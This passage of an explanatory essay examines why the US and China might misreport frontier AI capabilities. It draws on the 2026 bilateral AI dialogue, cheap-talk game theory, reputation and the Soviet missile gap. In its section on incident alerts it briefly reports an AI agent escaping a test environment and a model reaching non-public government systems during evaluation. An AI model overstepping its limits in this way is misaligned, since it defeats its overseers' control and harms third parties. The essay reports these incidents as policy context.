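# Why rival states might misreport their frontier AI capabilities, and what would make their reports credible

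## What do the United States and China tell each other about frontier AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Their companies compete for customers, and their governments compete for military and economic advantage. Both governments also worry that models could break into computer networks, help someone build a weapon, or act outside the control of the people running them. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of incidents.

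In these talks, as in arms control negotiations, each government knows things about its own country's systems that the other cannot see, and each may gain by making those systems look stronger or weaker than it believes they are. The government receiving a report has to decide how much of it to believe.

### What the developer knows first

A capability finding is a conclusion, usually from testing, about what an AI system can do. One example is "this model can take over a small company's network without human help". Another is "this model cannot copy itself to another machine", though a negative finding like that is much harder to establish.

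Developers usually test a new model during training and again before release. To test for hacking ability, testers build tasks that simulate real attacks, such as breaking into a mock company network that has weaknesses. They give the model tools (a command line, a browser, somewhere to keep notes), let it work for hours, and record each step. Then they count the tasks it finished and often compare the score with what skilled people manage. Experts also probe the model by hand for behaviour that no fixed task would bring out, which is known as red-teaming. Some developers let a government testing body or an outside firm repeat part of the work. The finding is a judgement about what the scores imply outside the test. The testers' efforts to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, can change that judgement a great deal.

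Once a model is public, a rival government can do much of this testing itself. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the rival can download them and run any test it likes. If the developer only sells access, the rival may be able to buy it, though the developer can turn customers away and the model's safeguards will block some of what a tester wants to see. Before release, outsiders have neither option, and only the developer has the weights, the test logs, and its staff's experience of using the model at work.

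Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic released in April 2026, shows why governments care about this gap. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks raised high-level concern in both countries. Anthropic's testers could study that ability before anyone in Beijing could.

Economists use "private information" to mean what one side knows and the other cannot observe directly. In frontier AI, developers have private information that their own governments lack, and each government has some that its rival lacks. Companies build the models, so the US government knows what American developers tell it and what its own testers find, and the Chinese government depends on Chinese developers in much the same way. A developer's finding therefore reaches its own government first and the rival government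 later, if at all, and it can be lost or distorted at either step.

### Misreports and honest mistakes

Game theorists would call the reporting government the sender and the rival that hears the report the receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and chooses what message to send. After getting the message, the receiver chooses what to do. The United States and China each play both roles.

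An overstatement is a report that makes a state's AI look more capable than its government believes it is. An understatement is a report, or a silence, that makes it look less capable than its government believes. Both definitions compare the report with the sender's belief and leave the truth out of it, which takes some getting used to. It helps to pretend for a moment that capability is a single number. Let $c$ be what the model can really do, $b$ what its government believes it can do, and $r$ what the government reports. Then the receiver's problem is

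$$r - c = (r - b) + (b - c).$$

The sender chooses the misreport, $r - b$, but does not know about the honest error, $b - c$. Suppose a model could complete 75% of a set of hacking tasks, but hurried testing leads its government to believe the figure is 60%, and the government tells its rival 40%. The report is 35 points too low, with 20 points from deliberate understatement and 15 from honest error. If the same government had claimed 75% to look strong, it would have overstated what it believed, but the figure would have happened to be correct.

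The receiver sees only the report $r$, so it cannot tell whether the report differs from the sender's actual capability, or how much of any difference is deceit. Better tests reduce honest error, but they don't stop a government from getting an accurate result and reporting something else. To address deceit, the receiver needs either a way to check the report or a change in what the sender gains by lying.

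A government can mislead by leaving things out of a report in which every sentence is true. Omissions usually understate capabilities, as when a government describes four models and does not mention a fifth. They can also overstate them. If officials announce that a model took over a test network but do not add that the testers gave it a working password, the model looks more capable than the officials know it to be. There is no sharp line between misleading omission and ordinary secrecy. No state tells its rivals everything, and a receiver that treated every gap as deception would never believe anything. Silence misleads mainly when the receiver had some reason to expect a report, so it matters what the United States and China have promised to tell each other.

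### The record of 2026

Official talks on AI between the two countries began with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which followed from a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November. The two governments disclosed little about it. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, described an exchange of views on AI's risks and global governance. SecurityWeek reported that the US National Security Council called the discussions of each side's approach to safety "candid and constructive". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

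After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chow found that, two months later, the governments had announced few details. Tsinghua CISS, a security policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a complaint that China had still not set out a clear public agenda for the renewed talks and was letting the Americans set much of it.

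The American side did then make a specific proposal. On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported. Chinese state media mentioned only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry added that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during that round of trade consultations, a remark that appears in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (First under the trade mechanism, that is; Geneva came earlier.)

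Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two AI passages, which are nearly identical. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and gave it the same purpose. Both announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The passages contain no other commitments. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or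 what a notification would contain. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

A Chinese commentary published in the following weeks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), supplies some of the missing detail. It comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary lists what needs settling: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report them.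 The last item is the closest the public discussion comes to enforcement, but it is a commentator's wish that neither government has adopted.

On 10 November, Bessent added model testing to the American agenda. In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and he repeated that they would have a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list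 pre-release testing as a topic, so for now the only basis for expecting an exchange of testing methods is Bessent's statement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The next day, Bessent highlighted the leaders' agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers how each state will use AI but gives no information about what either state's AI can do. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders also differed on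 the way forward, with Trump rejecting global AI regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The AI dialogue has formally met once, in September, as part of the trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry. The phrase "next exchange" in both governments' texts fits that count. It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date for it separate from the leaders' summit. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), about what the dialogue should take up next, still described the session as set for that month. Bessent's account of Shenzhen, as relayed by AsiaOne, did not mention a session. Officials may have met quietly or treated the summit as the exchange,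 but as of early December there seems to be no public sign of a separate meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Methods, alerts and findings

People use "sharing information about AI risk" to describe three things that differ a good deal in what they reveal and in how much the receiver has to trust the sender.

Testing methods are the easiest to share. An American official might explain how to build a realistic mock network, how long to let a model run, or how to notice that a model is holding back. The Chinese side can check whether the method works by trying it on its own models, so it hardly needs to trust the Americans. Sharing methods carries some risk, since a good test of a dangerous skill can also help someone train a model in that skill, and a government could pass on only its second-best methods. Still, a method discloses little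 about any particular model, which is probably why cautious proposals start here. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical best practices that excludes access to US models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes reciprocal exchange on model evaluation methods and incident reporting, according to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina.

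An incident alert warns that something has already happened, and two recent events suggest what one might concern. Tsinghua CISS mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The United States and China have published no threshold for sending an alert, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether either event would have called for a message to Beijing. Nor have they said who staffs the channel or what the receiver should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites, worries that without shared criteria one side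 could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Without an agreed threshold for reporting, silence on the channel could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, that officials thought the event too small, or that they chose to hide it. If the two governments had agreed to report any escape from a test environment within a day, silence would at least amount to a claim that no such escape had occurred. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum with regular meetings and a narrow scope, drawing on the agreement under which the two militaries already consult about maritime encounters. Regular meetings would let each side ask why the other had reported nothing.

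A rival would most want findings about the capabilities of particular models. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, defended the talks in Chow's report as a way to get "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She asked how Washington could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chinese officials can read these remarks, which suggest that the US might exploit any model weaknesses they disclose.

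Neither of the September passages on AI requires either government to share findings about any model or provides for checking what the other side reports. Bessent's November remarks, as reported, add the sharing of methods but not of findings. The incident channel will still reveal some findings, since a warning that a model has escaped from its test environment also reveals that the model exists and can escape. But alerts cover only incidents, so a model that performs alarmingly well in a test without escaping would not trigger one.

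Either government could still volunteer a finding. An American official in Miami could tell a Chinese counterpart that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended networks, or that it can't. The Chinese official would have only the American's word and a guess at his motive for giving it.

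## When does an unverified report carry information?

An official who describes an unreleased model to a rival that cannot check the description is using what game theorists call cheap talk. The official gives up nothing by sending the message, and it binds nobody. Such talk is sometimes worthless, but two governments whose interests overlap enough can learn something from each other's unverified claims, and game theorists can specify fairly exactly how much.

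### Why rivals can't simply tell each other the truth

The pessimistic case comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight when both sides know that war is costly. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less the $20), so both would prefer any peaceful split that leaves each with more than $30. Because fighting wastes something, such splits always exist, provided that the states don't enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are disputing.

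Disagreement about strength can make those splits unacceptable. If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. With these numbers, agreement becomes impossible once each state puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

Fearon argued that two fully rational states with the same evidence would make the same estimate of a war's likely outcome, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Both would gain by sharing what they know and avoiding the war, which leaves the question of why they don't.

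His answer is that each state wants to avoid war but also wants a good share of the $100. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to protect its chance of a successful first strike. Fearon showed what this does to communication by adding a stage to a simple bargaining game. State B can announce anything it likes about itself, and then state A decides how much to demand. Suppose A would demand less after some announcements than after others. Every possible B, weak or strong, would then make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand. A would hear the same words from all of them and would learn nothing about which one it faced. So A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and war is exactly as likely as if B had kept quiet. (Fearon proved this for cases where A does not pick its demand at random, and conjectured that it holds generally.)

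The problem hurts honest states as well. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight.

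Fearon's example about capability, as opposed to resolve, is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. His estimate was better informed, because Japanese intelligence knew the Russian forces in the region well, while Russia knew little about Japan's reformed army. Russia therefore refused to compromise. Japan could not correct the mistake by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A government with an unreleased model that can break into its rival's networks faces much the same problem.

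Fearon was cautious about how much of history this explains. If private information about capabilities often mattered, he wrote, the diplomatic record should show leaders concluding that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders routinely revise their views of an opponent's resolve. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, also objects that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in fighting.

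Honest reports would also solve only one of the two problems that Fearon identified, because states would still be unable to bind themselves to keep a bargain. A state may attack a rival that is about to become much stronger because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even when both know each other's strength perfectly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's arguments to a race for superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous one. Better information about a rival's progress could even lead a state to attack sooner.

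The result on announcements assumes that every kind of sender wants the same response. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) has a similarly structured proof that if every sender, whatever its intentions, wants more cooperation from the receiver, a costless message cannot show which kind of sender sent it. If the message costs some senders slightly more than others, it carries some information, which is the principle behind costly signals.

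Statements can also have consequences that some senders don't want. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state, besides giving in or standing firm, can build arms, look for new allies or strike first. A hostile statement may provoke one of these reactions, so a state with little at stake has a reason not to make it. Words alone can therefore change what others believe about a state's intentions.

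### How much a biased sender can convey

A state may want its rival to overestimate its AI capabilities, but only by a certain amount. Suppose two governments both fear criminals who use AI to break into hospitals, and one tells the other how good its newest model is at hacking so that both can prepare. It might exaggerate somewhat so that the other prepares faster, but it would not want the other to waste large sums on a threat that doesn't exist.

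The standard model of this situation is by two economists. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's by a limited amount. In the simplest version, the sender's capability $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender knows $c$ exactly, so there is no honest error. It sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action $a$, which is the level of capability it prepares for. The losses are

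$$L_R = (a-c)^2, \qquad L_S = (a-c-b)^2.$$

The receiver wants to prepare for the true capability, $c$, while the sender wants the receiver to prepare for $c+b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. (In the calculation on misreports and honest mistakes, $b$ stood for a government's belief instead.) Both sides know $b$.

If the receiver believed exact figures, a sender with capability 0.40 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.05 from every report, and the sender would then add 0.10. The inflation would continue until exact figures carried no information.

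Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the sender in this game. The models mostly stopped at the first step, announcing the true value plus their bias. A receiver who has learned this pattern can subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. This strategy isn't stable, because a sender facing such a receiver would do better to exaggerate more.

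A vaguer message can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one its capability falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies and repairs errors in the original proof, and the theorem stands. A few lines of algebra give the positions of the intervals.

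Call the cutpoints between intervals $t_1, t_2$ and so on, with $t_0 = 0$ and $t_N = 1$ at the ends. A receiver who learns that $c$ lies between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$ does best to prepare for the midpoint, so

$$a_j = \frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}.$$

A sender exactly at the cutpoint $t_j$ must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it. Otherwise senders just to one side of the cutpoint would switch messages. Its ideal action is $t_j + b$, and because the loss depends only on distance, that ideal must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

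$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2}.$$

Substituting the midpoints for $a_j$ and $a_{j+1}$ and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is wider than the one below it by $4b$. The $N$ widths have to add up to 1, which fixes the width of the lowest interval:

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

This width must be positive, so $N$ messages are possible only if $2bN(N-1)$ is less than 1.

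With a bias of 0.05, one twentieth of the scale, three messages are possible because $2 \times 0.05 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.6$, which is below 1. A fourth would raise the result to 1.2. The lowest interval is $(1-0.6)/3$, or about 0.13 wide, and the next two are about 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cutpoints near 0.13 and 0.47. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives a direct formula for them, $t_i = i/N + 2bi(i-N)$.

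| Report | Capability, if the sender wants to look stronger | Receiver prepares for | Capability, if the sender wants to look weaker | Receiver prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The sender with capability 0.40 from the earlier example shows why nobody lies. It wants the receiver to prepare for 0.45. If it reports "middle", the receiver prepares for 0.30, and if it reports "high", for 0.73. Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45, it truthfully reports "middle". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the next message up is "high", which would make the receiver prepare for more than it wants.

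The last two columns of the table cover a sender that wants to look weaker by the same amount, so $b = -0.05$ and every cutpoint $t$ becomes $1-t$. In both cases the receiver learns most from a report that goes against the sender's known wish. If a state wants to look strong, a report of "low" places it in the bottom 13% of the scale, while a report of "high" covers more than half of the scale.

Even three vague words help both sides considerably. With no report, the receiver prepares for 0.5 and its average loss is $1/12$, about 0.083. With the three messages, its loss falls to about 0.016, a reduction of roughly 80%. The sender's average loss is 0.086 if the receiver believes nothing, 0.018 with the three messages, and only 0.0025 if the receiver always learns the exact truth. So a biased government would be better off, on average, if it were unable to exaggerate, which is one reason it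 might accept checks on its own reports.

Larger biases leave room for fewer messages. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the thresholds as $1/(2N(N+1))$. Three messages are possible for biases from $1/24$ up to $1/12$, and two from there up to $1/4$. At $1/4$ or more, the sender can convey nothing. The weakest possible sender, with a capability of 0, shows why. With a bias of $1/4$, it wants the receiver to prepare for $1/4$. If it admits its weakness, the receiver prepares for 0. If it sends the same message as every other sender, the receiver prepares for the average, $1/2$. Both are equally far from what it wants, so with any larger bias even this sender would rather hide its weakness, and no sender would honestly report "low".

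Fearon's bargaining game resembles a case of very large bias, because state B wants the smallest possible demand however weak it is. A capability report that the United States or China makes while bargaining over chip export controls is probably similar. A report about a danger that both want to contain is closer to the small-bias case, so the same official could be credible on one topic and not on another.

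Even when the sender's bias is small, its messages may carry no information, because there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, says whatever it likes. For messages to carry information, both sides need a shared understanding of what each one means, which is hard to maintain when AI improves within months. An official who called a model's hacking ability "high" in March may mean something different by "high" in September.

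Fast progress can also make reports more informative, because in the model their informativeness depends on the size of the bias relative to the receiver's uncertainty. If rapid change doubles the range of capabilities that the receiver thinks possible, and the bias stays the same, a fourth message becomes possible. But the bias may grow too, since each government has more to gain from a false impression if each new generation of models raises the military stakes.

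Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise laboratory experiments in which subjects reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, but often reveal more than the theory predicts even in its most informative equilibrium. It is unclear whether this carries over to ministries, which have time to plan and much more to lose.

### When the receiver doesn't know which way the sender leans

The calculations so far assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias. Often it won't. One government may want to look strong to deter an attack, and another may want to look weak to avoid one, and an outsider may be unable to tell which of them is talking. (Reports that several audiences hear at once make the guess harder.)

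Uncertainty about the direction of the sender's bias can make talk more informative. With a bias of 0.25, a sender whose direction is known conveys nothing. Suppose instead that the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to want to look stronger or weaker by 0.25, and that the sender chooses between "high" and "low". By symmetry, the receiver's two possible actions lie equally far above and below 0.5, and the sender picks the report that leads to the action closer to its ideal. A sender that wants to look stronger says "high" whenever $c + 0.25$ is above 0.5, which means its capability $c$ is above 0.25. A sender that wants to look weaker says "high" only if its capability is above 0.75. Averaging over all senders who would give each report, the receiver should prepare for a capability of about 0.69 after "high" and about 0.31 after "low". The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083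 to 0.048.

A report of "high" still carries some information here because it might come from a state that wants to hide its strength but is so strong that it admits it. If the receiver knew that the sender wanted to look strong, it would learn nothing from the report. *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Madarasz and Li, 2008) studies experts with hidden biases more generally and finds that in many settings both sides do better when the expert doesn't have to disclose its bias. Hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate more precisely, and the less biased expert may also be able to when biases may run in opposite directions.

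This improvement holds only on average, and a particular report can mislead badly. In the example, a state with capability 0.30 that wants to look strong reports "high", and its rival prepares for 0.69. A state with capability 0.70 that wants to look weak reports "low", and its rival prepares for 0.31. If the rival knew whether the state wanted to look strong or weak, it could at least tell which way to correct its estimate.

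The result also depends on the sender being equally likely to lean either way, and on both sides knowing this. As the receiver grows more confident about which way the sender leans, the situation approaches the case of a known bias. Uncertainty does harm in a different kind of game, which Chung and Harbaugh tested in laboratory experiments. An expert recommends one of two actions to a decision maker, who can also decline both. When the decision maker was unsure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts pushed the action that a biased expert would not favor, in order to seem trustworthy. For the same reason, a government that does not exaggerate might understate its models' capabilities to avoid sounding like one that does.

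Checkable evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that if the receiver is unsure which way an expert is biased, some experts can still manipulate the receiver by choosing which facts to reveal.

The limits on what an unverified report can convey change again if the direction of the sender's bias depends on its capability in a way that both sides understand. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), a paper about electricity markets, uses a general result that only finitely many distinct messages are possible when the bias always points the same way, but that their number has no upper limit when strong senders want to look even stronger and weak ones even weaker. AI rivals may well have the reverse pattern, with the weaker side boasting and the stronger side playing down its lead, and the no-limit finding does not cover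 that case.

### Talk before an arms race

States can also report what they intend to do, and theory gives more reason to think these reports can carry information. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each state almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but would want to arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a state wants to arm whatever the other does. Each state knows its own preferences but not its rival's.

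Without communication, even that small chance can cause an arms race. Suppose 1% of possible governments will arm regardless, and the rest differ in how much risk they will tolerate. The most nervous of the rest arm if they see even a 1% chance that their rival will. They bring the total to, say, 2%, which leads slightly calmer governments to arm, bringing it to 3%, and so on. If there are always enough governments at the next level of nervousness, this continues until everyone arms, although 99% of them would have preferred that nobody did. Baliga and Sjöström call this a multiplier effect, and under their conditions it makes an arms race certain however small the initial chance is.

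In the model, the two states then exchange free messages before deciding whether to arm. If governments determined to arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Talking works there because most of the conflict came from fear, which both sides want to dispel. As with capability reports, success isn't guaranteed, since the two states might still ignore the messages and arm.

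The model's assumption that almost every government would prefer mutual restraint is doubtful for frontier AI. Leaders who believe that the first country to build a much more capable system will gain a lasting advantage would want to press ahead even if their rival stopped, so their government is one of the model's determined ones. Trump's resistance to new guardrails and to global regulation is some evidence that his government is of this kind, but a government that preferred mutual restraint would talk the same way if it expected its rival to race. The assumption looks safer for narrower choices. For example, Trump and Xi have both said that they want restraint on letting AI start a major military operation without human involvement.

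The other difficulty is that each state in the model talks once and decides once, while a government developing AI decides again whether to hold back with every large training run. It may state its intention honestly and then change its mind after a rival's breakthrough. To keep reassuring each other, the two governments would have to talk roughly as often as they make these decisions. And since the messages concern willingness to hold back, a government could believe all of them and still know little about what its rival's models can do.

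### A reputation for honesty

A state that expects to deal with the same rival for years has another reason to tell the truth. Fearon acknowledged in a footnote that talk can carry information if the same states are likely enough to meet again in sufficiently similar circumstances. Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) builds a theory on this idea. If other states catch a state bluffing, they are less likely to believe it in later disputes. Being believed is useful, so a state will sometimes admit that a minor issue isn't worth a fight so that it stays credible on the issues that are.

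A rough calculation shows what this requires. Let $G$ be what a government gains from one successful misreport, and $V$ what it gains in each later round of talks from being believed. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that it gives to the next round compared with the present one. If its rival finds out about the lie with probability $q$, and never believes it again afterwards, honesty pays when

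$$G < q\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,V.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and a 50% chance that a lie is discovered, the government should tell the truth unless the lie is worth more than 4.5 rounds of credibility. Rapid progress in AI could change each of these terms.

The government may come to put much less weight on the future. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance, each round, that the race will be decided before the next one, after which its credibility will be worth nothing. Then $\delta$ falls to 0.6, and a lie worth three quarters of one round is enough to tempt it. More frequent meetings would help, because the race would be less likely to end between them. The gain from a lie, $G$, may also grow if leaders come to think that events in one particular year will settle who stays ahead.

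The threat never to believe a liar again is also questionable. Ignoring all reports hurts the receiver as much as the sender, so after a lie both have reason to forgive and start over, and a sender who foresees this has less to fear from lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines which arrangements survive when the two sides can renegotiate in this way. With quadratic losses like those above and very patient players, truthful reporting can survive, but the receiver has to get more of the benefit than the sender. Washington and Beijing would each find it hard to accept such terms when reporting, though each would be the receiver half of the time.

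Even when a report turns out to be false, it can be hard to tell whether the government lied. Suppose a government reports in March that its model can't take over a company network, and in June outsiders show that it can. The government may have lied, or it may have made an honest error, since better testing tools may have become available after March. If rivals treat every such case as a lie, they will punish honest governments, but if they always accept the excuse, the risk of discovery won't deter lying.

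When a model is going on sale, a rival government can test it within months of hearing a report about it, soon enough for the result to affect the next round of talks. Reports about models kept for internal or military use may never be tested this way, so a government could tell the truth about released models for years while lying about the others. The circumstances aren't similar enough to meet Fearon's condition, so an accurate record on released models is only weak evidence that the same government is telling the truth about a model it never intends to release.

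## Why would a state overstate its AI capabilities?

A government that overstates its AI capabilities hopes someone will believe it and act differently. The audience could be a rival planning an attack, an American official deciding which chips China may buy, a foreign customer, or the government's own public. These audiences care for different reasons, and some are much more likely than others to discover the truth.

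### What a reputation for strength can buy

The most obvious motive is to deter an attack. A government that fears sabotage or military pressure might claim that its AI can break into a rival's power grid, and that it would retaliate this way if attacked. If the rival believes this, it is less likely to attack because it expects more damage in return. Even a weak state may find the bluff attractive, because it only has to seem able to do serious damage and doesn't have to claim that it is ahead.

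A state that looks stronger can also get better terms in a bargain. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, war was worth $30 to each when the odds were even. Suppose one state thinks the odds are even but persuades its rival that it has a 70% chance of winning. The rival now values war at only $10 (30% of $100, less the $20 cost of fighting), so the bluffing state can demand almost $90 instead of almost $70. If the rival doesn't believe the claim, it will refuse a demand that high. In talks about AI, a promise not to build a dangerous model is valuable only if the state making it could build one, so a government that seems close to doing so can demand more in return for its restraint.

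China has another motive, which is to weaken the case for US export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China to slow its AI development. These restrictions cost American companies sales, so they are hard to justify unless they work. If US officials conclude that Chinese developers are keeping up anyway, companies that want to sell chips have a better argument for lifting the controls. Beijing could encourage that conclusion by exaggerating how good Chinese models are or how many chips China can make for itself.

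Anthropic suspects Beijing of something like this. Its policy post *2028* (2026) says the main voices in China calling the controls futile seem to be Communist Party officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Executives at Chinese AI companies complain instead that they can't get enough chips. Their complaints are somewhat more believable than the official line, because they give Washington a reason to keep controls the executives want lifted. Anthropic has an interest here too, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls.

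The boast could easily have the opposite effect, because an American official who hears that China has nearly caught up may decide to tighten the controls. Anthropic, for example, agrees that Chinese models are not far behind, but it attributes this partly to loopholes in the controls and to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and it concludes that Washington should close the loopholes.

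A state might overstate its AI capabilities to attract foreign customers, allies and engineers. A company that builds its software around one country's models, or a government that relies on them for defence, will find it expensive to switch later, so both care about who will be ahead in five years as well as which model is better today. Engineers think in a similar way when deciding where to work. If an exaggerated claim convinces enough of these people that a state is ahead, the money and talent they bring may help make the claim true. But customers can usually try a product before they commit to it, so it is safer to exaggerate the next model than the current one.

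Leaders also want to show their own public that the national effort is succeeding, but people may then expect to see results. Mihalka (1982) recounts in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels threatened Britain with the V-1 flying bomb long before it was ready, and Germans began to wonder why their government wasn't using it. Domestic politics can also favor exaggerating the rival's capabilities, because an official who wants a bigger budget does better if the rival looks strong. This mattered a good deal in the most famous case of overstatement.

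### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the impression that his country had many more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than it did. These missiles can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and they called its supposed lead the missile gap.

The Soviet missile bluff began with a real success. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to a CIA (1960) review of his statements, Khrushchev said that his country had "outstripped" the United States in developing ICBMs. Time's *Shooting Match* quotes an interview in which he proposed a peaceful rocket contest.

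A year later Khrushchev began to make claims about missile production. In November 1958 he also demanded that the Western powers give up their position in West Berlin, and his government set a six-month deadline (George and Smoke, 1974, *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*). On 5 February 1959, with the deadline running, he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He once bragged that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Mihalka quotes one Soviet reply from 1960, telling Americans who doubted the numbers that the country had "Enough!"

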